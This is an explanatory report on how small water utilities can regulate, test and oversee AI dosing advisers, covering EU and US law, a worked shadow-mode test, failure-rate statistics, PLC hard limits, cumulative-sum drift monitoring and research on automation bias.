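The 2026 amendments ease the rules for small organisations, but mostly for small vendors, which can use a simplified form for technical documentation and run a quality system in proportion to their size. The training duty on operators is now softer. They must support staff in developing their knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. When the Commission writes guidance, it must pay particular attention to small firms and local public authorities.

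A waterworks owned by its town may not count as a small firm, however few people work there. The EU's standard definition generally excludes an enterprise if public bodies control 25% or more of it.

### EU duties that follow the product

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts duties on manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network, regardless of the buyer's size. It would cover a PLC, a SCADA program or a dosing adviser installed at the plant, along with any remote servers that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. It mostly doesn't cover services that customers use only through a website.

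Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and must generally provide security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from functionality updates. The example utility could then install an urgent patch without also accepting an untested dosing model. Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, though they do not have to give it to customers.

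Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to inform affected users. This duty also covers products sold earlier. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act.

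However, the Cyber Resilience Act is about security. If an AI adviser recommends too little alum after a wildfire, that error is not a flaw an attacker could exploit, so the manufacturer would not have to report it under the Act.

The new Product Liability Directive covers that kind of failure, but only after someone has been hurt. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, can presume the product was defective.

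Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a customer who fell ill could sue the dosing adviser's vendor, but the utility would still have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a boil-water notice. The directive's main benefit to the utility is probably indirect, because a vendor cannot use a clause in the utility's contract to limit what it owes an injured customer.

### The United States

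American rules for small operators mostly concern security and emergencies. Under section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated systems, and write an emergency response plan. They must review both every five years. The example utility is just above the threshold, while Braham, with about 1,700 people, is below it.

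Water systems serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people had to certify their latest assessments to EPA by 30 June 2026, less than four weeks before the attacks in Minnesota. A utility can use the assessment to list the AI it uses, but the law does not mention AI or require vendors to answer questions for the assessment.

EPA tried to go further in 2023 by having states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the policy that October after three states sued, with AWWA's support. AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) instead backs H.R. 2594, a bill in Congress that would create an independent organisation, led by the sector and overseen by EPA, to set minimum requirements suited to each system's needs. The bill might give small systems rules they could follow, but it would place the duties on utilities, and a utility cannot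 meet a duty to understand its AI unless the vendor cooperates.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage electricity grid, and its supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires utilities to plan for risks from vendors. When utilities buy covered equipment, their plans must address how vendors will notify them of incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and let them verify that software is genuine. The standard applies only to computer systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid, so a small co-op that only distributes power locally may have no such systems.

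Low-impact systems come under a different standard, CIP-003. Since April 2026 it has required utilities to be able to identify and disable a vendor's remote access to those systems. This helps a co-op control who can connect, but it doesn't provide any information about a vendor's model.

Even CIP-013 has limited force against vendors. It requires a utility to have a process for asking vendors questions, but it does not cover the contract's terms or the vendor's performance. Larger utilities benefit mainly because so many of them must ask the same questions, which gives vendors a reason to prepare answers.

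Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts how far government can limit people's use of computing, but it also directly addresses AI in infrastructure. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) covers facilities that such a system controls "in whole or in part". The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It must do this "after deploying the system", when it has already lost most of its influence over the vendor. An AI system that recommends doses for staff to enter by hand would probably not count as controlling the plant.

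The original bill would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An earlier text, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), also required them to review and test their policy every year and include a fallback for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement, and the enacted law only requires deployers to develop the policy.

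That change formally spared operators a burden, but it may have spared vendors a larger one. Without it, no operator could lawfully have let a product control its plant unless staff could switch the AI off, so vendors would have had to make that possible. A utility with three employees could have cited the statute instead of negotiating for an off switch. European banks can cite DORA to their vendors in the same way.

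Federal action in 2026 has not filled the gap. The AI clause that GSA proposed for federal purchases would help a town waterworks only if vendors offered the same terms to everyone.

### Do exemptions leave small operators with less information?

Exempting small operators saves them paperwork, but it may remove a vendor's reason to tell them anything. The rules above justify this concern only in some cases.

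| Rule | What decides coverage | What a small operator outside it is spared | What it may go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether a member state has named the operator as critical | Duties on competent oversight, logs and reporting | Instructions with accuracy figures and known limits |
| CIP-013 | How much the equipment matters to the grid | A supply-chain risk plan | Vendor notices that larger utilities must seek |
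| US water risk assessments | Population served | An assessment and an emergency plan | Nothing from vendors, which owe nothing under the rule |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The type of product | Nothing, since the duties are the manufacturer's | Nothing, if the product is covered |

Small operators lose information when a vendor's duties depend on who the buyer is. The AI Act is the clearest case, because one status determines both what the operator must do and what the vendor must tell it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, a vendor owes the same updates to a village waterworks and a national grid company that buy the same controller.

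The loss under the AI Act may be smaller than it looks. The European Commission notes that any buyer, critical entity or not, can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its tender. A vendor that already sells to a critical entity will have written the instructions, and another copy costs almost nothing. The example utility could ask for them in one line of its purchase documents, and an American utility could ask a vendor that also sells in Europe. This will not work with a vendor whose customers are all small, or with one that sells an old design under the exemption.

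### Who should carry the burden

These rules reflect a dispute about who should be responsible for a plant's AI, the operator that runs the plant or the vendor that can inspect and change the model.

Montana's law puts the duty on the operator. The joint guidance from CISA mostly does too, describing AI's risks in operational technology as risks that owners and operators "must carefully manage", though it also calls for more openness from vendors. The best reason for putting the duty on the operator is that only the operator can act in time. The vendor does not know that the alum supplier changed last week or that the turbidity meter needs cleaning, and it cannot walk to the pump and turn it off. Dividing responsibility can also mean that nobody acts, as with the default password at Aliquippa.

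Making operators legally responsible for a vendor's AI does not give them the means to oversee it. A law can make the operator's three staff answerable for an update the vendor did not announce, but they still will not know that it happened. They may be blamed for a decision that an engineer at another company made.

The US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy took the opposite view on software security, arguing that the burden should move from small businesses and local governments to the organisations best placed to reduce the risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is built on the same idea. The strongest argument for this idea is cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor with 200 customers could test its adviser properly in storm conditions for $50,000, or $250 per customer. If each customer instead commissioned its own $12,000 audit, they would spend $2.4 million in total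 and probably learn less. The vendor can also fix a fault once for all its customers.

Opponents answer that a vendor cannot test its product on every river, and that it will pass the cost on or stop serving small customers. Vendors may also try to avoid such duties. Under the European Union's amendments, the vendor determines a product's intended purpose, so it can describe a dosing tool as an aid to efficiency. The rule about dangerous failures limits this, but only if someone challenges the description, which a small buyer is unlikely to do.

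Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing decisions to AI makes it less clear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. They want to limit what the AI may do by itself and keep people in authority over high-consequence decisions. That is sensible for a plant with a control room, but at the example utility the person with that authority is asleep for part of the night, so equipment that works without them has to provide more of the protection.

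The two sides disagree less about most individual tasks than their general positions suggest. Only the vendor can disclose the model's version, its known faults and the changes in an update, while the operator is the only one who can check the doses against conditions in its own river and decide to stop. They mainly disagree about who pays when both fail, for example when a vendor changes the model without notice and a tired employee enters the dose without checking. None of the rules described here settles that between the utility and the vendor, so it has to be settled in the contract, where the small operator is weakest.

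Legislators could help small operators without settling who is to blame. They could keep small operators exempt from the operator's paperwork and still require vendors to give every customer the same instructions and fault notices. A vendor that already writes these for a large utility would pay almost nothing extra. A small vendor with only small customers would have to write them from scratch, but the EU now lets such firms use simplified documentation, which suggests that the burden need not be heavy.

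## Testing before the system goes into use

The laws and contract terms described so far seldom oblige a vendor to show that its AI works at one particular small plant, so the operator has to find out for itself. The best time to do this is before anyone depends on the product. Suppose the company behind the example utility's alum adviser offers an add-on that recommends a chlorine dose every hour. Plant staff would still set the chlorine pump themselves, which makes the add-on advisory AI. They could test it in about four months, with 45 hours of their own time and some outside help. (The add-on, its test results and its costs are all illustrative.)

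| Step | Staff hours | Records | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the task and the unacceptable errors | 4 | Permit limits, notes on past incidents | A call to the state regulator to confirm the limits |
| Collect past cases | 16 | Three years of SCADA readings, chlorine log, maintenance log | Integrator, 4 hours, to export the readings |
| Run the AI on the cases | 6 | The finished case file | Vendor, to load the file |
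| Run it in shadow mode for 90 days | 15 | Daily log of doses and water samples | Integrator, 6 hours, to set up a one-way data feed |
| Decide | 4 | All the results | Independent engineer, 4 hours, to check the reasoning |

At the hourly rates used earlier, the staff's time would cost $1,800 and the integrator and engineer $2,300.

### Writing down the task and the unacceptable errors

Chlorine kills germs at the plant, and a small amount, called the residual, has to stay in the water to protect it in the pipes. *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment* (Sato, Belo and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Brazilian plant that keeps its residual between 0.2 and 1.0 milligrams per litre. Too much chlorine is also harmful, because it reacts with organic matter in river water to form by-products that researchers have associated with cancer. US rules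 limit the two main groups of these by-products to 80 and 60 micrograms per litre.

Staff first write one page stating what the AI is for and which errors they will not accept. They can borrow a checklist from *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), a simulation study that evaluates AI controllers on infection risk, breaches of the chlorine limits, total chlorine used, how evenly chlorine spreads through the network and how smoothly the dose changes. Vendors will mostly advertise lower chlorine use, which can easily raise the infection risk.

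At the example utility, staff aim for a residual of 0.8 as the water leaves the plant. They count a recommended dose as unacceptable if it would leave less than 0.5 or more than 1.5. They also rule out any dose based on an impossible reading, such as zero chlorine while the pump is running normally, because the adviser should give a warning instead.

CISA's guidance includes a fictional example of such a page, for an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets numerical targets for the benefits, including 25% less downtime, but none for false alarms, which need only be "rare". The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure would probably cost more. A small operator should instead set its firmest numerical targets for errors.

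### Running the AI on past cases

The staff collect 100 cases from three years of records: 40 ordinary days spread over the seasons, all 30 storms, 20 sensor faults and 10 events they knew about in advance, such as hydrant flushing or a holiday weekend. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports of another vendor's product that plant staff may have information about a coming rise in demand that the AI lacks, which is why the staff include the planned events. Few plants keep good records of sensor faults, but staff can create fault cases by copying an ordinary day and changing one reading to zero, the previous day's value or ten times the true value.

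The vendor must not have trained the adviser on the days used to test it. This example assumes that the vendor trained it on data from other plants. If the vendor wants to train it on the utility's history, staff have to set the test cases aside before sending any data, which leaves fewer storms for training.

The records show what happened after the dose that staff chose, but the adviser may recommend a different one. Staff can estimate how much chlorine the recommended dose would have left by subtraction. If they added 2.0 milligrams per litre during a storm and 0.8 remained, the water used up 1.2, so a recommended dose of 1.5 would have left about 0.3, which is too low. This estimate is rough because the amount of chlorine used up depends partly on the dose and on how long the chlorine is in the water, so staff should treat results close to a limit as undecided.

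A simpler method, which Sato and colleagues used, is to score the adviser on how closely it matches the staff's past doses. But an AI that copied the staff perfectly would also copy their mistakes and any habit of adding too much.

Their results show why the cases should come from different years. The best chlorine model had an error of 0.07 milligrams per litre on test data from early 2023, using a measure that gives large misses extra weight. On 12 days in April 2024 its error was 0.40, more than a quarter of the plant's average dose of 1.45. An untuned version of the same model was slightly worse on the 2023 data but better in 2024, with an error of 0.27. Tuning had reduced the average miss in 2024 but worsened the largest misses, which are the dangerous ones in disinfection. Sato and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to causes such as rain, sensor noise and equipment downtime,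 all of which belong in a case file.

Suppose the example adviser gives acceptable answers on all 40 ordinary days, in 27 of the 30 storms, in 9 of the 10 planned events and in only 12 of the 20 sensor faults. These separate results are much more useful to the staff than the overall score of 88%.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. This shows whether the AI receives the right readings and how well it performs in the river's current conditions.

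Each day, one person sets the chlorine dose as usual, tests a water sample and records the dose and the result before looking at the adviser's recommendation, which could otherwise influence the dose. It is safer to keep the recommendations off the control screen and read them from a log the next morning, because a tired person on call may start using them before the test ends. A spreadsheet can apply the same subtraction to all 2,160 hourly recommendations from a 90-day test. The test should include the stormy season, and staff should extend it if the weather stays dry.

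Shadow mode is a weaker test when the AI uses the residual as an input, as Sato and colleagues' models did, because that reading reflects doses the staff chose during the trial. The adviser may seem accurate partly because experienced staff are keeping the water steady. Once staff follow its recommendations, a slightly low dose changes the next reading, which changes the next recommendation, and the trial will not have shown whether the error shrinks or grows. For the first month of real use, staff could follow the adviser only on weekdays, when someone is there to take extra samples.

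### Using, restricting or refusing it

The staff should decide how they will respond to each possible result before they see any results. They might reject the adviser if it recommends an unsafe dose on even one ordinary day, and restrict it if the unsafe doses occur only in storms, during planned events or after sensor faults. Under these rules, they would restrict the example adviser. Staff would ignore it whenever a meter looked doubtful, and would set the dose themselves in storms and during planned events. This would remove much of the adviser's value, since staff most want help during storms.

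Before excluding the adviser during storms, the staff should count their own errors in the same way. If the doses they chose left too little chlorine in 4 of the 30 storms, the adviser's 3 errors would not be a good reason to exclude it. The staff could instead work out their own dose in a storm and use the higher of theirs and the adviser's, as long as it stays under the upper limit. The water would then get too little chlorine only if both doses were too low.

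The vendor may offer to fix the faults and ask for the cases that the adviser failed. Staff can share those, but they need some fresh cases for the second test, since the vendor will have seen the old ones. If the utility adopts the adviser, staff can use the case file as a reference set and rerun it after updates.

### What a clean result proves

If the adviser had instead made no unacceptable errors in its first 300 recommendations, staff might reasonably feel that it was safe, and yet its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. This estimate uses a rule for surgeons who have had no deaths so far, from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). After *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

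If the adviser fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*, which gives approximately 3/*n*. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, since an adviser that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. At 24 recommendations a day, a 1% rate would mean one failure about every four days.

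A water utility would want a much lower failure rate. To show that the adviser fails less than once in 10,000 recommendations, staff would need to see 30,000 without a failure, which would take more than three years. The vendor would almost certainly release a new version in that time, and staff would have to start the count again.

Even these figures are too optimistic for hourly recommendations. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure. River conditions usually change little from one hour to the next, so an adviser that is right at two o'clock will probably be right at three. The 300 recommendations cover only twelve and a half days. If each whole day counts as one trial, there are 12 trials, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives an upper limit of 22% for the share of days with failures.

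The chance of failure is not constant either, because storms are harder than ordinary days. If the 90 days of shadow mode included five storms and the adviser handled them all, it could still fail in up to 45% of storms. Handling 30 storms from past records without a failure would lower that limit to about 10%, so the staff should test the adviser on every storm they have on record.

Some statisticians consider the rule too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. If staff added up the 1% limits for three products that each had 300 clean trials, they would get 3%, although all three are unlikely to be that bad at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using what people already know about the risk as well as the trials. If 20 similar plants had used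 the same version for a year without trouble, the staff could reasonably expect fewer failures than the rule allows. But staff should expect more failures if the vendor never trained the adviser on water as muddy as this river's.

Four months of testing can reveal that an AI gives bad advice, but it can't show that an AI that gives good advice is safe enough to run without protection. Operators therefore also need limits outside the AI.

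### When most alarms are false

The add-on also includes an alarm that warns when the residual is about to fall too low. Suppose it catches 90% of these events and goes off wrongly in 2% of normal hours. Suppose also that there are 10 events in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

The alarm catches 9 of them. It also goes off in 2% of the other 9,990 hours, which is about 200 false alarms. Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. Most are false because real events are so rare, as with the "pump health" alarm.

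Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more events. If false alarms fell from 2% of normal hours to 0.1%, there would be about 10 of them, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. If the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real even if the system caught all 10 events. The staff should therefore ask the vendor whether the alarm can be made less sensitive, for instance by having it wait for two bad hours in a row, and then use past events to see how many it would miss.

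Shadow mode is much better for measuring how often the alarm goes off wrongly than for measuring what share of real events it catches. In 90 days there would be about 43 false alarms, enough to estimate their rate fairly well. There would probably be only two real events, so the staff would learn almost nothing about the share it catches.

Whether 209 alarms are too many depends on how much work each one takes. If the person on call can check the chlorine reading on a phone in a few seconds, nine early warnings may be worth the trouble. If every alarm means a drive to the plant, they are not, since roughly three quarters of the hours in a week fall outside normal working hours. CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to mistakes. After a month of pointless night drives, people may also start ignoring the alarm, even the few times it is right.

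### Why good benchmark scores do not settle the matter

A vendor whose product uses a language model may cite the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores usually measure how often a model is right on a single try, but a plant needs an assistant to be right every time staff ask, however they word the question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November 2026, measured that difference by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

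The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also became much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and more than 29 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better because it tended to fail the same questions on every try. Such faults are easy to find because a tester only has to ask the question once to see the error. But across all the models, only about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong. The rest came from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

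When one of the better models failed a group, it usually got only one of the four variants wrong. A utility testing the assistant that reads alarm logs should therefore ask about each log several times, with small changes such as a different pump number or order of events. It should be especially careful with photographs of gauges and screens, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A wrong answer may also look as convincing as a right one. Bochman warns in *AI Guardrails #1* that generative AI can invent a dosing recommendation and present it with full confidence.

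The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People got about 91% of the original questions right on their single attempt, fewer than the best models. The chlorine adviser is a small predictive model, so staff need not repeat identical cases, but they should still try slightly different ones. For both kinds of AI, the larger problem is that a benchmark does not include storms on this river or the faulty meter at this plant.

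### How the site test compares with official guidance

CISA's staged testing is more demanding. It starts on test equipment, moves to realistic systems, and only then proceeds to the live plant. The realistic systems can include "hardware in the loop", meaning real controllers connected to a simulated process.

The example utility's past cases largely serve as the early tests, and shadow mode is a cautious form of the live test. The utility skips the realistic simulation in between, which seems acceptable for advisory AI because a person still sets every dose. An AI that sets the chlorine pump itself would need that simulation, because there is no other safe way to find out how it reacts to the effects of its own doses. CISA accepts simulated controllers when the test does not need to model physical effects, so an integrator could do part of the testing without spare equipment. If neither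 the vendor nor the integrator will run a realistic simulation, the utility should keep the AI advisory.

Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (2026) describes the full process at one wastewater plant in Los Angeles County. Over 24 months, an engineering firm will install extra instruments, build models for the plant and test them in shadow mode before staff supervise automatic dosing. The project is expected to save the plant $80,000 a year in chemicals. The example utility spends only $15,000 a year on chlorine in total, so it could not justify such a project on its own.

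### Deciding not to adopt

Even the 45-hour test may not be worth doing. These tools save chemicals mainly by reducing the safety margin that staff add because they cannot predict upcoming conditions. The possible savings therefore depend on the size of that margin, which staff can check from their own records before testing.

The best reported savings from advisory tools, whose recommendations staff can accept or decline, are large. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes a plant in Pima County, Arizona, that cut its disinfectant feed rates by 49%, and one in Wilmington, Delaware, that is on track to save about $250,000 a year. The Woodland-Davis Clean Water Agency in California routinely saves 10% to 15% on chemicals. Two employees of Jacobs, an engineering company with an interest in such projects, wrote the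 article, and they report no failures. Most of their examples are large wastewater plants. At a plant in Rhode Island, use of another chemical fell by 15% although staff at first followed only about 40% of the recommendations, so some of the saving may have come from people paying closer attention to the dose.

Suppose the chlorine add-on costs $1,500 a year. If it saved the example utility 10% to 15% of its chlorine, the saving would be $1,500 to $2,250 a year. After paying for the add-on, the utility would gain at most $750 a year and would need more than five years to recover the $4,100 cost of the test. A 49% saving would be worth $7,350 a year and recover that cost in under nine months. If the records show that the residual is usually close to the 0.8 target, the staff can decline the add-on that afternoon.

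If the residual is usually 1.4 milligrams per litre, the utility could reduce its dose substantially and may not need AI to do it. With water that uses up 1.2 milligrams per litre, lowering the residual from 1.4 to 0.8 cuts the dose from 2.6 to 2.0, or by 23%. A conventional controller could achieve much of this by measuring the residual and adjusting the pump. An engineer can read its rules, which makes it much easier to check than a learned model. However, as Water Online notes, it reacts to current conditions and cannot anticipate a rapid change, so staff still need some margin for storms.

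A hybrid control system may be a good compromise. The Water Research Foundation's *A Hybrid Intelligent Control System to Optimize Chlorination Processes* (2024) describes one in which a standard formula for chlorine decay predicts the dose and machine learning corrects the formula's errors. A small utility could ask the vendor to cap the correction at, say, 10% of the dose. If the machine learning failed, the formula would still give a reasonable dose.

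A utility also has good reasons to wait. Water Online's *We Bought The AI Tool Too Early* describes a utility that concluded it should have put its data in order first. Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association, advises small water systems to begin with pilots such as leak detection or demand forecasting. Missing a leak wastes water but is less dangerous than missing a chlorine dose, which can make people ill. The Los Angeles County project should also publish free practical guidance when it ends, around 2028.

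Waiting has drawbacks beyond the lost savings. A plant that adds too much chlorine exposes its customers to more by-products every day. When the most senior employee retires, the others may have to manage storms without that person's experience or a tool built on past records. Bochman argues that small utilities face the strongest pressure to adopt AI and have the least capacity to govern it. He also doubts that bans will last, because AI will arrive in new versions of the SCADA systems that utilities already use.

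A utility that declines the add-on should record why, and what would lead it to reconsider, such as a retirement, a higher chlorine price or good results from a similar plant. It should also keep logging every storm, faulty meter and chlorine sample. After two more years at ten storms a year, the example utility would have 50 storms to test the next product on instead of 30.

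## Monitoring, hard limits and human control in daily operation

A hard limit is the simplest protection against errors that testing misses. Equipment outside the AI enforces this bound on settings, and the AI cannot change it. Staff can set a hard limit without understanding the model, because the right limit depends only on which settings keep the water safe.

Suppose the integrator has tested the chlorine add-on on a simulated plant, and the utility now lets it set the chlorine pump directly, which makes it controlling AI. On an ordinary day the water uses up 0.7 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so a dose of 1.5 leaves the target residual of 0.8. In a storm the water uses up 1.2 and needs a dose of 2.0. (All the plant figures in this section are illustrative.)

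### Limits in the PLC

Every hour the add-on sends a dose to the PLC that runs the chlorine pump. The PLC applies these checks:

| Check | Rule | If the rule is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Band | The dose must be between 1.2 and 2.6 | The PLC rejects it and returns to conventional control |
| Speed | The dose may rise by at most 0.4 an hour and fall by at most 0.1 | The PLC rejects the change and keeps the current dose |
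| Silence | A new dose must arrive every hour | After two hours without one, the PLC returns to conventional control |
| Result | A separate analyser must show a residual between 0.5 and 1.5 | After ten minutes outside that range, the PLC returns to conventional control and phones the person on call |

The band comes from three years of plant records, in which the doses set by staff ranged from 1.3 to 2.4. The dose is allowed to rise faster than it falls because too little chlorine does harm sooner than too much.

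Conventional control here means a fixed chlorine dose of 2.0. As long as the water uses up between 0.5 and 1.5 of that, the residual stays between 0.5 and 1.5. This wastes chlorine on ordinary days and creates more by-products, but the plant can run this way until morning. If the residual is still wrong two hours later, the cause may be the pump itself or an empty chlorine tank. In that case, the PLC stops sending water to the storage tanks, and the town uses the water already in them.

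The integrator should write the limits into the PLC's program as fixed numbers. If they are settings on the SCADA screen, any person or program that can write to SCADA can also widen them. The PLC's key switch, set to "run", then protects them from remote changes, and an independent engineer can check them in the ladder logic. The limits also protect the plant from staff errors, such as typing 20 instead of 2.0.

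Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on the same approach, which places non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Thapa and colleagues describe a broader version, "bounded deployment", which also restricts what the AI can connect to and requires human approval for some actions.

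### What still gets through

A dose can be inside the band and still be wrong. Suppose a storm arrives and the add-on keeps the dose at 1.5, which leaves a residual of only 0.3. The band allows 1.5, and the speed rule does not apply because the dose has not changed. Only the analyser can catch the error, but it measures the water after the chlorine has had about an hour to react, when an hour's worth of poorly disinfected water is already on its way to the tanks. The integrator could reduce this risk by raising the minimum dose to 1.8 when the river's turbidity exceeds 50 units.

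A faulty sensor can defeat the analyser check if the add-on and the PLC share it. For example, if their shared chlorine meter reads 0.4 too high, water with a residual of 0.4 appears to be exactly on target, so the add-on does not correct the dose and the PLC does not raise an alarm. A separate analyser prevents this unless the same problem affects both instruments, such as a blockage in a pipe that supplies them both. When two meters disagree, staff need a hand test to find out which is right.

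Slow errors are the hardest to notice. Suppose the add-on's own chlorine meter gets dirty and reads slightly higher each day, so the add-on reduces the dose by another 0.005 a day. No single change comes near the speed limit, and the residual takes 60 days to fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

### Tracking the gap with a running sum

To detect a slow error, staff can compare the AI's dose with one from a simple formula. An engineer could fit this one to the plant's records:

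dose = 1.3 + 0.02 × water temperature in °C, plus 0.5 if turbidity is above 50 units

At 10°C the formula gives 1.5 for clear water and 2.0 in a storm. It is probably less accurate than the AI, but it does not change when the vendor releases an update or the chlorine meter gets dirty.

Each day a spreadsheet subtracts the AI's average dose from the formula's. A positive gap means that the AI is adding less chlorine than the formula would. The gap varies from day to day, so a single value means little. The cumulative-sum rule adds up the part of each gap that is larger than normal:

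S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

- *t* is the number of the day.
- *x(t)* is the gap on that day.
- *m* is the usual gap when the AI is working well. Here it is 0.02, the average from the 90 days of shadow mode.
- *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. A common choice is half the smallest lasting change that staff want to detect quickly. For a change of 0.10, *k* is 0.05.
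- *h* is the alarm threshold, here 0.20.
- *S(t)* is the running sum, which starts at 0. The "max" stops it from going below 0, so a long run of small gaps cannot hide a later fault.

With these values, the spreadsheet adds each day's gap to the sum and subtracts 0.07. In this series, the AI starts giving too little chlorine on day 4:

| Day | Gap x(t) | Gap minus 0.07 | Running sum S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
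| 1 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 (alarm) |

On day 3 the sum would be −0.05, so the rule resets it to 0. The alarm comes on day 8, the fifth day of the fault. If gaps of up to 0.15 sometimes occurred in shadow mode, a single-day alarm would have to ignore every value in this table.

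Without random variation, the sum for the dirty meter passes 0.20 on day 19. The residual is still about 0.7 at that point, and the analyser's limit would not trip for another 41 days.

A lower *h* detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Staff can try different values on the shadow-mode records and choose one that gives no more false alarms than they have time to investigate. A second sum with the signs reversed, max(0, S(t−1) − x(t) + m − k), detects doses that are too high. CISA recommends the same general approach, statistical process control, in its example of monitoring an AI that predicts equipment downtime.

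An alarm shows only that the doses recommended by the AI and the formula have diverged. Staff then need to test the water by hand, check the meters and rerun the reference set to see whether the product has changed. The running sum can miss errors that the AI and the formula share. If the turbidity meter sticks at 10 units during a storm, both may recommend a dose suited to clear water. A wildfire upstream could make both wrong without changing the gap between them. Daily averages also hide an error that lasts only a few hours.

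### How well people catch wrong advice

The usual safeguard against the remaining errors is to have a person approve the AI's recommendations, but in experiments people often accept wrong advice. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully than when working alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures do not carry over directly to plants, because no plant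 would keep an AI that was wrong 12 times in 40. But like the radiologists, plant staff would typically see a long run of good advice before the first bad dose recommendation.

Other medical experiments found the same effect. In a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. A written reason from the vendor with each dose may therefore not make errors easier to catch.

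The evidence from industrial control is more mixed. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, respond to faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87, in four groups with different kinds of support. In the two simpler faults, an AI that diagnosed the problem and listed the steps to fix it helped people recover faster and perform better overall. In the hardest fault, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI did not significantly improve performance. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A simpler measure, filtering out less important alarms, did reduce errors in the alarm flood. A small plant could ask its integrator for alarm filtering before paying for AI.

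Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested what happens when automation fails to act. In a simulated air traffic control task, 204 students had to prevent 30 potential collisions. Automation resolved the conflicts by itself for half the students and only highlighted aircraft that might conflict for the rest. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, and students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many they caught.

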